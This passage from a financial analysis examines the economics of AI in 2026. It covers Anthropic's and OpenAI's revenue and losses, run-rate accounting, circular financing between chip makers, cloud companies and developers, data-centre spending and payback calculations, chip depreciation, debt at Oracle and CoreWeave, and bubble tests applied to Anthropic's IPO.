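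Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is approximately 900%, which normally means that last year's customers, including those who left, now spend nine times as much in total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, so if the retention figure covers all customers, those it had a year ago account for nearly three-quarters of current revenue. Companies trying a product and forgetting to cancel are unlikely to explain a ninefold increase, but some of it could come from start-ups that raised more money and spent it on tokens.

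Customers have committed to little of this spending in advance. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. According to Kahn, Anthropic had contracts at the end of June guaranteeing about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than its revenue in the previous three months.

Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of the buyers there are presumably other businesses, so these sales don't make Anthropic dependent on three customers. But all three companies sell competing AI products and could steer buyers towards them or ask for a larger share of each sale.

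Anthropic estimates that another 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. These customers paid real money, but Anthropic would lose that revenue if it fully enforced its rules. Those who were copying the model may also sell a cheaper rival to Anthropic's other customers.

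### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI spent more than twice what it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Dina reports these figures, based on investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal:

| 2026 | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

The loss grew while the margin improved, because revenue rose by almost 50% and costs by about a quarter. If both kept growing at those rates each quarter, OpenAI would make an adjusted profit in about five quarters. Few companies grow that fast for that long, and part of the recent increase followed what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts", which rivals can copy.

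OpenAI's revenue is also weaker evidence about enterprise AI than Anthropic's. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now provide most of the company's revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), but consumers and advertisers could still provide almost half. Advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year by August.

In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.18 from customers for every dollar of adjusted costs. OpenAI took in 48 cents and had to cover the other 52 cents with investors' money. The two companies may not adjust their figures in the same way.

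### One company, several revenue figures

Depending on the method, Anthropic's annual revenue in autumn 2026 was anything from $35 billion to $80 billion:

| Method | Annual revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Recognised revenue for the 12 months to September | $35 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | $68 billion |
| Sacra's run-rate estimate for the end of October | $80 billion |

All of these measures are valid. The first describes the past, and the last fairly describes a single moment. A fast-growing company's run rate can even underestimate its future revenue. Anthropic's run rate had just passed $9 billion in January 2026, and the company then brought in over $33 billion in nine months.

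A run rate can overstate a vendor's future revenue when growth stops. Software companies used to calculate run rates from subscriptions, so customers had already agreed to pay most of the money. A run rate based on token usage multiplies one busy month's revenue by 12, even though customers can leave at any time. The vendor can also choose the month, so an unusually large project in September would be counted 12 times.

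OpenAI's change from about $70 billion to $50 billion had a different cause. Both figures were run rates, but the larger one, as Mills reported, was an attempt to count sales made through partners in the way Anthropic does. Under accounting rules, a company books the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it is acting as an agent for someone else. An invented breakdown shows how the same business can produce both headlines:

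| Annualised sales | Net booking | Gross booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold directly by OpenAI | $45 billion | $45 billion |
| Sold by partners, who keep $20 billion of the $25 billion that customers pay | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Headline revenue | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Minus the partners' share, recorded as an expense | – | $20 billion |
| Left for OpenAI | $50 billion | $50 billion |

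The quarterly results support the lower figure. At a pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would sell $4.2 billion in one month. That leaves an average of $2.9 billion for each of the quarter's other two months, which is plausible after a second quarter that averaged $2.2 billion a month. At a pace of $70 billion a year, it would sell $5.8 billion in one month, leaving an average of only $2.1 billion for each of the other two. By OpenAI's own method, monthly sales would have had to fall below the second-quarter average and then nearly triple.

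Landymore writes that people took the lower figure as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders claimed. The change is poor evidence of that because it didn't reduce OpenAI's cash. It is better evidence that investors shouldn't rely on a run rate without knowing how the company calculated it.

The choice of method also affects the comparison between the two developers. If gross booking raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion, that revenue would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from $7 billion to $3 billion. OpenAI's margin would improve from −109% to −78%, although its loss would not change.

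### What cloud companies disclose

Amazon, Google and Microsoft report revenue for their cloud businesses, but those totals mix AI with ordinary services such as storage and databases. When a cloud company gives a figure for AI, it tends to be a run rate that the company defines in its own way. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI business had passed $13 billion in annualised revenue, but it did not give the profit. That figure is far out of date, but later ones in the same form have the same weakness.

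Much of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from AI developers. Sacra's ratio of revenue to computing costs implies that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, most of it with cloud companies. The cloud companies also take a fee when they sell Claude in their marketplaces, so they earn money from Anthropic in two ways, as Fried points out.

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that its customers had signed contracts for about $625 billion of future business, and that OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of that. OpenAI can pay for its share only if its own customers or investors provide the money, so the $625 billion is not all demand from ordinary companies.

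### How circular financing works

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer. The developer spends all of it renting computing power from a cloud company, which uses $6 billion of that to buy chips from the chip maker.

| | Cash received | Cash paid | Sales booked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | $6 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Developer | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
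| Cloud company | $10 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | | | $16 billion |

The companies have booked $16 billion of sales, all to one another. The sales can all be legal and correctly recorded, because the cloud company did rent out computing and the chip maker did deliver chips.

The chip maker's profit rises even though it has paid out $4 billion more than it received. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, it reports a gross profit of $4 billion on them. It records the $10 billion investment as an asset rather than an expense because it now owns a stake in the developer. If that stake later becomes worthless, the chip maker will report a $10 billion loss, perhaps years after it reported the sales.

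Whether the deal was sensible depends on the developer's later sales to outside customers. If it uses the computing to build a product that they buy for $12 billion a year, it can pay its next computing bill itself. If nobody buys the product, the developer needs another $10 billion from the chip maker just to keep everyone's sales at the same level.

### Anthropic and its cloud investors

The cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic probably give them little control over how it spends their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly "strategic business partners".

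A deal from November 2025 closely resembles the invented example. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Even if Anthropic received the full $15 billion and spent it all on this contract, it would need another $15 billion from elsewhere.

The source of the money Anthropic pays cloud companies has changed. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Tully. At least 30 cents of every dollar it paid the cloud companies therefore came from investors, including some of the cloud companies themselves. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $2 for each dollar it spent on computing.

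Anthropic's cash balance also indicates that customers had paid for most of what it bought up to mid-2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. However, some of the money arrived only recently, and many of Anthropic's computing commitments are for future years, so it may still spend large amounts of investors' cash.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The same test is less reassuring for OpenAI. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, and it is also one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. OpenAI's revenue covers only 48% of its adjusted costs, so on average more than half of each dollar it pays a supplier comes from investors.

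OpenAI has also raised money from many other investors, so Microsoft is not simply getting its own money back. Those investors lose their money if OpenAI fails, while Microsoft keeps what it has already received. If they stop funding OpenAI, Microsoft would lose a large customer and part of the value of its stake at the same time.

### Coding tools between investors and developers

Some AI revenue passes through an additional company, one that sells coding tools built on other firms' models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, announced in November 2025 that it had raised $2.3 billion from investors including Nvidia and Google. Cursor's users can choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so some of what they pay goes to those developers. Google was therefore both an investor in Anysphere and one of its suppliers. Google had also invested in Anthropic, another of Anysphere's suppliers, which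 rents computing from Google.

Investors' money can end up in a model developer's revenue. Suppose an employer pays a coding-tool company $20 a month for an engineer's subscription, and the engineer uses tokens that cost the company $30. The model developer books $30 of revenue from what looks like an ordinary outside customer, but $20 of it came from the employer and $10 from the coding-tool company's investors. A venture fund that wants the coding tool to grow quickly can cover the loss, so this can happen even if no supplier invests in its customers.

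The difference does not appear in the developer's accounts, and even an honest developer may not know it. It becomes visible when the investors stop covering the $10. The tool's maker must then charge at least $30, limit usage or move users to cheaper models. But the maker may profit from most of its users and subsidise only the heaviest, in which case little of the developer's revenue is at risk.

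### Whether these deals finance real demand

Suppliers in many industries lend money to their customers. Car makers lend drivers money to buy cars, and few people consider those sales fake, because drivers repay the loans from their wages. Defenders of AI deals can make the same argument. They can also point out that a chip maker with spare cash knows more about the demand for computing than most banks do, and that a young AI company needs money to build its first model before it can make a profit. But telecom suppliers also lent to their customers in the 1990s, with much worse results, so the argument depends on who eventually pays.

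In the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra for $5 billion of short-term computing, which suggests it was running short. This is some evidence that demand for its products is real, but research can also cause a shortage, and a shortage doesn't show that customers would pay enough to cover the full cost of the computing.

A better test is the share of a vendor's revenue that customers pay out of their own earnings. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of revenue:

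| Customers | Revenue | Paid from customers' own earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established companies | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Coding tools that recover two-thirds of their token costs from established companies | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Start-ups spending venture capital | $2 billion | None |
| Total | $10 billion | $7 billion |

The share is 70%, so up to $3 billion of revenue depends on investors continuing to fund other companies. Some of that $3 billion may be well spent, since a start-up with no earnings today may have them in two years, but it would be the first revenue to disappear if the funding stopped. A high share also does not guarantee that AI is useful, because profitable companies can waste money too.

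No developer publishes this figure, but the filing allows a rough estimate of one part of it. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. The 500 companies have combined revenue of about $20 trillion a year. If the half that pay Anthropic have annual expenses of $10 trillion to $16 trillion, they paid it at most $2.5 billion to $4 billion in the quarter, or 15% to 24% of its revenue.

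Some of the rest must come from profitable smaller firms, foreign companies, individual subscribers and start-ups. Ramp's data suggest that companies with venture capital spend almost ten times as much on AI per employee as those without outside investors. The five largest customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so the answer could change considerably depending on who they are. If they are profitable companies that use Claude in their own work, that quarter passes the test, but if they are companies selling coding tools below cost, part of it comes from the same venture funds that finance the start-ups.

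## How much revenue would repay the spending on data centres

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would be small compared with spending on data centres even if all of it came from customers' own earnings. In their latest quarters, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had about $239 billion of capital spending, nearly nine times the two developers' combined revenue. Data centres earn money for years, so the revenue their owners need each year depends on how long the chips last, what it costs to run them and what return investors require.

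### Spending, cash and borrowing

The figures below for July to September 2026 come from Fitzgerald and from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese comparison of the companies' results. Oracle, a database company that now builds data centres for AI developers, ended its quarter in August. Its results come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and its spending plan comes from 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a report on its earnings call.

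| Company | Capital spending in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter | Planned spending for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |
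| Total | $238.7 billion | −$31.5 billion | |

Amazon's and Microsoft's spending includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat like purchases. Microsoft would have spent about $5 billion more if suppliers had delivered all its data-centre capacity on time. The first four companies had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the past 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

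Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter, but its capital spending was 121% of the cash from its operations, which left a shortfall of $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A $5.2 billion European Union fine and a $3.2 billion build-up of inventory explain most of the shortfall. The fine is unrelated to AI, but the inventory grew because Alphabet was preparing to sell its own AI chips. Alphabet plans to spend at least $63 billion on data centres and equipment in the fourth quarter.

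Alphabet covered the shortfall with $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June, it had already announced raising $84.8 billion from shareholders (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). A company doesn't have to repay the money it raises by selling shares if its data centres earn too little, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of whatever the data centres earn.

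Some of the borrowing does not appear in these companies' accounts. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are therefore providing about $33 billion.

### How much of the spending is for AI

None of the five companies publishes its capital spending on AI alone. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the third-quarter total, but AWS also needs equipment for ordinary storage and databases. The increase in Amazon's spending is a better guide to its spending on AI, because Amazon (2026) attributes the increase primarily to AI. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion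 in the year to September.

*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its third-quarter total on short-lived assets. These were mainly GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors that also run ordinary cloud services. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) reports that a year earlier the share was only half. Part of the rise came from higher memory and storage prices, so Microsoft's computing capacity has grown by less than its spending.

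Industry forecasts suggest that AI accounts for most spending on technology infrastructure. Analysts surveyed by S&P's Visible Alpha expect this spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending alone at about $765 billion in 2026. The two forecasts may cover different companies, so the $25 billion difference isn't a measure of non-AI spending.

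### The payback formula

Suppose a company invests a sum today and receives the same amount, A, at the end of each year for n years. At a required return of r, the investment pays for itself if it equals the value today of those receipts:

Investment = A / (1 + r) + A / (1 + r)² + … + A / (1 + r)ⁿ = A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

Rearranging gives the amount the company must recover each year:

A = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

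Banks use the same formula to set mortgage repayments. The company also has to pay for electricity, staff and maintenance, so the revenue it needs is A divided by the share of revenue left after those costs.

Take $100 billion of spending, with 60% on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last 20. If investors want 10% a year and 60% of revenue is left after operating costs, the calculation is:

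1. Chips: $60 billion × 0.264 = $15.8 billion a year
2. Buildings and power: $40 billion × 0.117 = $4.7 billion a year
3. Revenue: ($15.8 billion + $4.7 billion) / 0.6 = about $34 billion a year

The chips' lifetime has a large effect on the result:

| Lifetime of chips | Revenue needed per year for each $100 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | $48 billion |
| 4 years | $39 billion |
| 5 years | $34 billion |
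| 6 years | $31 billion |

The required revenue also rises from $34 billion to $51 billion if only 40% of revenue, rather than 60%, is left after operating costs. If the data centre opens a year late, the requirement is $38 billion, because investors wait another year for their 10% return. It is also $38 billion with Microsoft's mix of 75% short-lived assets. The 60% assumption looks reasonable for a large cloud company. AWS kept 39% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit after deducting depreciation, which the formula handles separately, so the share before depreciation must have been considerably higher.

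The owner of the data centre must receive the $34 billion. If the owner rents all the computing to a developer like Anthropic, which spends about 58 cents on computing for each dollar of sales, the developer's customers have to pay about $59 billion. Meta, by contrast, uses its data centres itself and earns much of its return by selling more advertising, so comparing its spending with sales of AI products would miss most of the benefit.

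### Does cloud revenue grow fast enough?

If each $100 billion of spending requires $34 billion of revenue a year, the $404 billion spent in 2025 requires about $138 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, it requires $194 billion. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue that quarter was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

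By this rough test, cloud revenue has kept up with 2025 spending if chips last five years. Part of the revenue growth came from ordinary cloud services, Google's chip sales and developers spending investors' money, which makes the result look more favourable. Including Meta's spending in the $404 billion but leaving its extra advertising revenue out of the $157 billion has the opposite effect.

The spending forecast for the next two years would take more revenue to repay. The 2026 spending would require another $270 billion of revenue a year if chips last five years, or $380 billion if they last three. Adding 2027 brings the total for all three years of spending to about $820 billion or $1.15 trillion a year.

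Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. From the current annual rate of $184 billion, two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion. Suppose Amazon spends $300 billion in 2027, and 65% of its spending in both 2026 and 2027 goes to AWS. AWS's share for the two years would be $338 billion. Repaying that would take $116 billion of extra revenue if the chips last five years, or $162 billion if they last three. The growth Jassy expects would cover either amount, but not AWS's spending in 2028 as well. According to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, AWS has signed contracts for $578 billion of future business, which makes the forecast more believable if the customers can pay.

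### How long chips last

Alphabet assumes that servers and networking equipment last six years. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that AI chips last only two to three years, and estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

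The number of years over which Alphabet depreciates its servers affects its profits by billions of dollars. About 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking. If technical infrastructure made up nearly all of its $51.4 billion in capital spending that quarter, the servers and networking equipment cost about $33 billion. That one quarter's purchases will add $5.6 billion a year to depreciation over six years, or $11.1 billion a year over three. Alphabet's depreciation rose by 49% in the past year while its capital spending rose by 114%, so even on its own assumption about how long servers last, most of the cost of the building boom has yet to be deducted from its profits.

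Changing the accounting assumption doesn't change how long a chip can earn money. A chip that works for ten years may stop being worth running after four, because a newer chip could make better use of its power and space. The more new chips cost, the longer it is worth keeping old ones. Suppose a hall full of old chips earns $50 million a year after running costs, and new chips using the same power would earn $200 million. If the new chips cost $450 million, recovering that over five years at 10% takes $119 million a year, leaving $81 million, so the owner should replace the old ones. If they cost $700 million, only $15 million a year is left, so the owner should keep the old ones.

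The most encouraging evidence on old chips comes from Oracle. Its chief executive Clay Magouyrk said in September that every GPU contract that expired in the previous quarter had been renewed or resold at 20% above its original price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. 龙 reports that customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs. These figures are hard to reconcile with a working life of two or three years.

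Oracle's renewals are weaker evidence about the chips companies are buying now. Its old chips date from 2022 or earlier, when far fewer existed, and they came up for renewal during a shortage. Chips bought in 2026 will be four years old in 2030, when they will compete with all the chips bought since. Rental prices have also fallen sharply before. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, rented for about $8 an hour during that year's shortage and about $2 by late 2024, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024).

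The payback formula assumes that a chip earns the same amount each year, but falling rents can raise the revenue needed at the start as much as a short chip life can. If chips last five years but their rent drops by a quarter each year, the $100 billion investment needs about $49 billion of revenue in its first year. That is slightly more than it would need if the chips lasted three years at a steady rent.

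### Published estimates of the revenue needed

The best-known early version of this calculation is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn took Nvidia's expected chip sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them to account for buildings, power and other data-centre costs. He doubled the result again to allow companies using the computing a 50% gross margin. This gave a required revenue of $600 billion a year, far above any estimate of AI revenue at the time.

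Cahn's calculation compared a year's purchases with a year's revenue. This works when purchases are steady, because each year's new chips then cost about as much as the old ones that wear out. When purchases are growing rapidly, it overstates the revenue gap, because most of the chips still have years of earning ahead. Cahn's result is now mainly of historical interest, because Nvidia's data-centre sales have since doubled to about $300 billion a year. The same calculation would now give $1.2 trillion in required revenue.

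Later estimates used different methods:

| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion a year | Cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | About $5 trillion by 2030 | $650 billion a year, forever | Investors earn 10% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031 | About $2.2 trillion a year by 2032, using the payback formula | Five-year chips, and spending that rises by an equal amount each year |

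The consulting firm Bain expected companies to fall $800 billion short of its $2 trillion revenue requirement, even if they moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in areas such as sales and customer support. Bain's requirement that revenue be four times investment is stricter than the payback formula. With spending of $500 billion a year, the formula requires about $1.4 trillion in revenue once each year's purchases only replace buildings and chips that wear out. The industry has passed Bain's investment figure four years early.

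JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion a year is much lower because it assumes the revenue continues forever. The bank's analysts compared that sum to every iPhone user paying about $35 a month. Investors would earn 10% a year on $5 trillion if $500 billion of the revenue were left each year after running the data centres and replacing worn-out chips. But replacing $3 trillion of chips every five years at the same price would cost $600 billion a year, which leaves almost nothing for investors. JPMorgan's total is therefore plausible only if replacement chips become much cheaper or last much longer.

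The Goldman Sachs model, as Wang and Chen cite it, is a forecast of spending. The $2.2 trillion in revenue comes from applying the payback formula to that forecast, assuming that 60% of spending goes on chips, the return is 10%, and 60% of revenue is left to repay the spending. This figure is the most uncertain in the table, because nobody would keep raising spending until 2031 if revenue had stopped growing in 2028.

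### What developers have promised to buy

Cloud companies build data centres partly because AI developers have signed contracts to use them. Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion, mostly because the reports use different dates and definitions.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus listed $637 billion of computing commitments. These include up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, in which case Anthropic would owe about $9 billion for the notice period, at $3.1 billion a month. Without the SpaceX deal, the total would be roughly $517 billion, so the lowest reported total probably leaves it out. Forlini's figure of up to $567 billion falls between the two.

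*The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), an essay published on 1 December by a prominent critic of the AI industry, gives the highest total. It cites an amended version of the prospectus for more than $895 billion of commitments, including more than $435 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel. This total is more recent than Fried's and isn't limited to computing, so the extra $258 billion could be new contracts, other kinds of purchases or both.

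The $435 billion is the most useful figure for judging the danger to Anthropic, because the company would owe it even if customers left. Spread evenly over seven years, the payments would be $62 billion a year. To keep its current ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need sales of about $107 billion a year, 57% more than its third-quarter pace. Paying the full $895 billion over the same period would require annual sales of $220 billion, more than three times that pace. Anthropic grew by 47% in its last quarter, so the $107 billion target is modest.

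OpenAI accounts for over $718 billion of the future business that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract, according to an estimate by The Information that Zitron cites. The three companies' contracts total about $1.9 trillion, so more than a third depends on a company whose revenue covers less than half its costs. Zitron calculates that OpenAI provided about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter. That equals OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter, so investors must have paid for everything else OpenAI bought.

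The cloud companies have also committed to large future payments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, of which $213 billion is due within a year, and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that haven't started. Some of these run past 2031. Zitron cites a November Federal Reserve report that puts the big technology companies' total for such arrangements at over $3 trillion. About $1 trillion is for leases that haven't begun. The other $2 trillion or so includes take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it, and guarantees to cover investors' losses if a data centre is worth less than expected when a lease ends.

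### Debt at Oracle and CoreWeave

A company that builds with its own profits can survive a bad investment. Suppose a $100 billion data centre earns 5% a year after depreciation instead of the 10% its owner hoped for. An owner with no debt still earns $5 billion a year, but one that borrowed $80 billion at 7% owes $5.6 billion in annual interest and so loses $0.6 billion a year.

Oracle is the most exposed of the five big spenders. It has $125 billion of debt, less cash than its larger rivals and a lower credit rating, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Its quarterly capital spending rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion in a year. Losing a large customer would hurt Oracle much more than a rise in interest rates. If it had to refinance all its debt at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay another $1.25 billion a year, which it could afford out of a quarterly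 profit of $4.7 billion.

Oracle's free cash flow was −$5.4 billion after $28.5 billion of capital spending, so its operations brought in about $23 billion, more than its total revenue of $19.3 billion. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance, and without those payments Oracle's cash flow would look weaker. Oracle says the $30 billion of AI contracts it signed in the quarter need no extra capital from it, because customers prepay or bring their own hardware. This moves much of the risk to the customers, but Oracle still has to provide the prepaid computing later, without receiving more cash for it.

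Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion of contracted business to become revenue within three years. That would average roughly $110 billion a year, compared with the total revenue of $90 billion or more it expects this financial year. If Oracle delivers on time and its customers pay, its debt looks manageable.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has no large older business to fall back on. It borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts, and repays the loans as the customers pay. In the third quarter of 2025, it paid about $310 million in interest, six times its operating profit of $52 million. CoreWeave has grown a great deal since then, but because its chips help secure its loans, how long they last matters to lenders as well as shareholders. If a customer fails after three years, the lender's security is three-year-old chips, probably when other lenders are selling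 theirs.

### The sceptics and the record of forecasts

Zitron argues that the technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to earn tens of billions, and that this revenue increasingly depends on whether two developers can pay. Zitron reports that Microsoft's AI revenue was about $34 billion in the financial year to June 2026, including $24.1 billion from OpenAI, while its capital spending was about $115 billion.

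The dependence on OpenAI is a serious weakness. The gap between $34 billion and $115 billion is less alarming, because under the payback formula only about $39 billion a year would recover that year's spending if chips last five years. But the $34 billion also had to pay for the AI chips that Microsoft bought in earlier years.

Zitron also adds the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion to the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of about $4.6 trillion. This counts much of the same computing twice. When Anthropic signs a contract with Google, and Google orders chips to fulfil it, the total includes both commitments, even though Anthropic's payments are supposed to cover Google's. The total would fairly describe the commitments at risk only if the developers stopped paying. Even then, the cloud companies could rent the computing to someone else at whatever price they could get.

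The strongest reply to the sceptics is that AI revenue has repeatedly grown faster than expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts made over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts' forecasts were also too low, though by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

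That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls the required revenue impossible, but a weaker reason to expect the revenue, because spending has also exceeded forecasts. In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $640 billion during the year, and by October they planned to spend at least $720 billion. Even if revenue far exceeds forecasts, investors can lose money if companies build for still more. Jassy's forecast for AWS belongs to the group that Todd found slightly too optimistic.

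In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had an estimated combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion. That revenue would have to grow by 50% a year to reach JPMorgan's $650 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly double every year to reach Bain's $2 trillion. Other companies' AI revenue will count towards either total, so the two developers could grow more slowly. But their growth cannot slow for long. S&P Global Ratings expects the five big spenders and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, the year Vellante considers riskiest.

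## Testing market prices for a bubble

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so a leading model developer now has a public market price. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering (IPO), according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company's value fell from $2.01 trillion when trading began to about $1.75 trillion at the close. That week, companies on Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value and then regained part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

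Investors are very unlikely to have learned enough about Anthropic's future profits in one afternoon to justify both of the day's prices. But we can't tell from the swing which price was more accurate.

Sources disagree even on the company's total value at the close. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a much lower figure for almost the same share price. The lower total implies about 13.4 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The larger count may include shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. If so, it is the better basis for a valuation, because those employees and lenders will also own part of the profits.

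### Price as fundamental value plus a bubble

Economists split the price of an asset into two parts:

Price = fundamental value + bubble component

Wang and Chen set out the condition that the bubble component must meet if investors are rational. It pays no cash, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow at their required return, r:

Bubble today = expected bubble next year / (1 + r)

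Suppose a share is worth $100 but sells for $150, and investors require a return of 10% a year. The $50 bubble must then be worth $55 on average a year later. With a 20% chance of bursting during the year, it must grow by 37.5%, to $68.75, if it survives (0.8 × $68.75 = $55). The more likely a crash is, the faster the price has to rise before it happens, so an investor who knows the share is overpriced can still have a good reason to hold it.

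Bubbles can also form because pessimists have little influence on the price. In some of the models that Wang and Chen review, investors disagree about a share's value, and those who think it is too expensive can't easily bet against it, so the optimists set the price. Anthropic's offering may have created these conditions. The company sold only about 5% of its shares, and after an IPO existing owners usually have to wait months before selling theirs. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI plans to add to that supply by selling its own shares in 2027. Anthropic's share price could fall when more of its shares reach the market, even if its prospects stay the same.

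### Fama's objection

Nobody can observe fundamental value, so a test for a bubble needs a model of it. The economist Eugene Fama objects that any such test is also a test of the model. Suppose investors expect a share to earn them $5 in cash next year, growing by 5% a year forever, and they require a 10% return. The share is then worth $5 / (10% − 5%) = $100. If it sells for $150, the extra $50 may be a bubble. But $150 is the right price if investors require a return of only 8.3%, or if the cash will grow by 6.7% a year instead of 5%, and no analyst can forecast decades of growth to within two percentage points.

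Bubbles may exist all the same, but anyone who claims to have found one has to defend a forecast as well as a calculation.

Revenue figures have the same problem. A share's price depends on future cash, so past revenue matters only if it changes investors' forecasts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, but even growth like that doesn't prove that there is no bubble. If investors paid a price that assumed 60% growth in a quarter, news of 47% growth should lower it. Wang and Chen point out that revenue can also mislead when supplies are short, because customers may order twice as much as they need and cancel once supply catches up.

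### What Anthropic's share price requires

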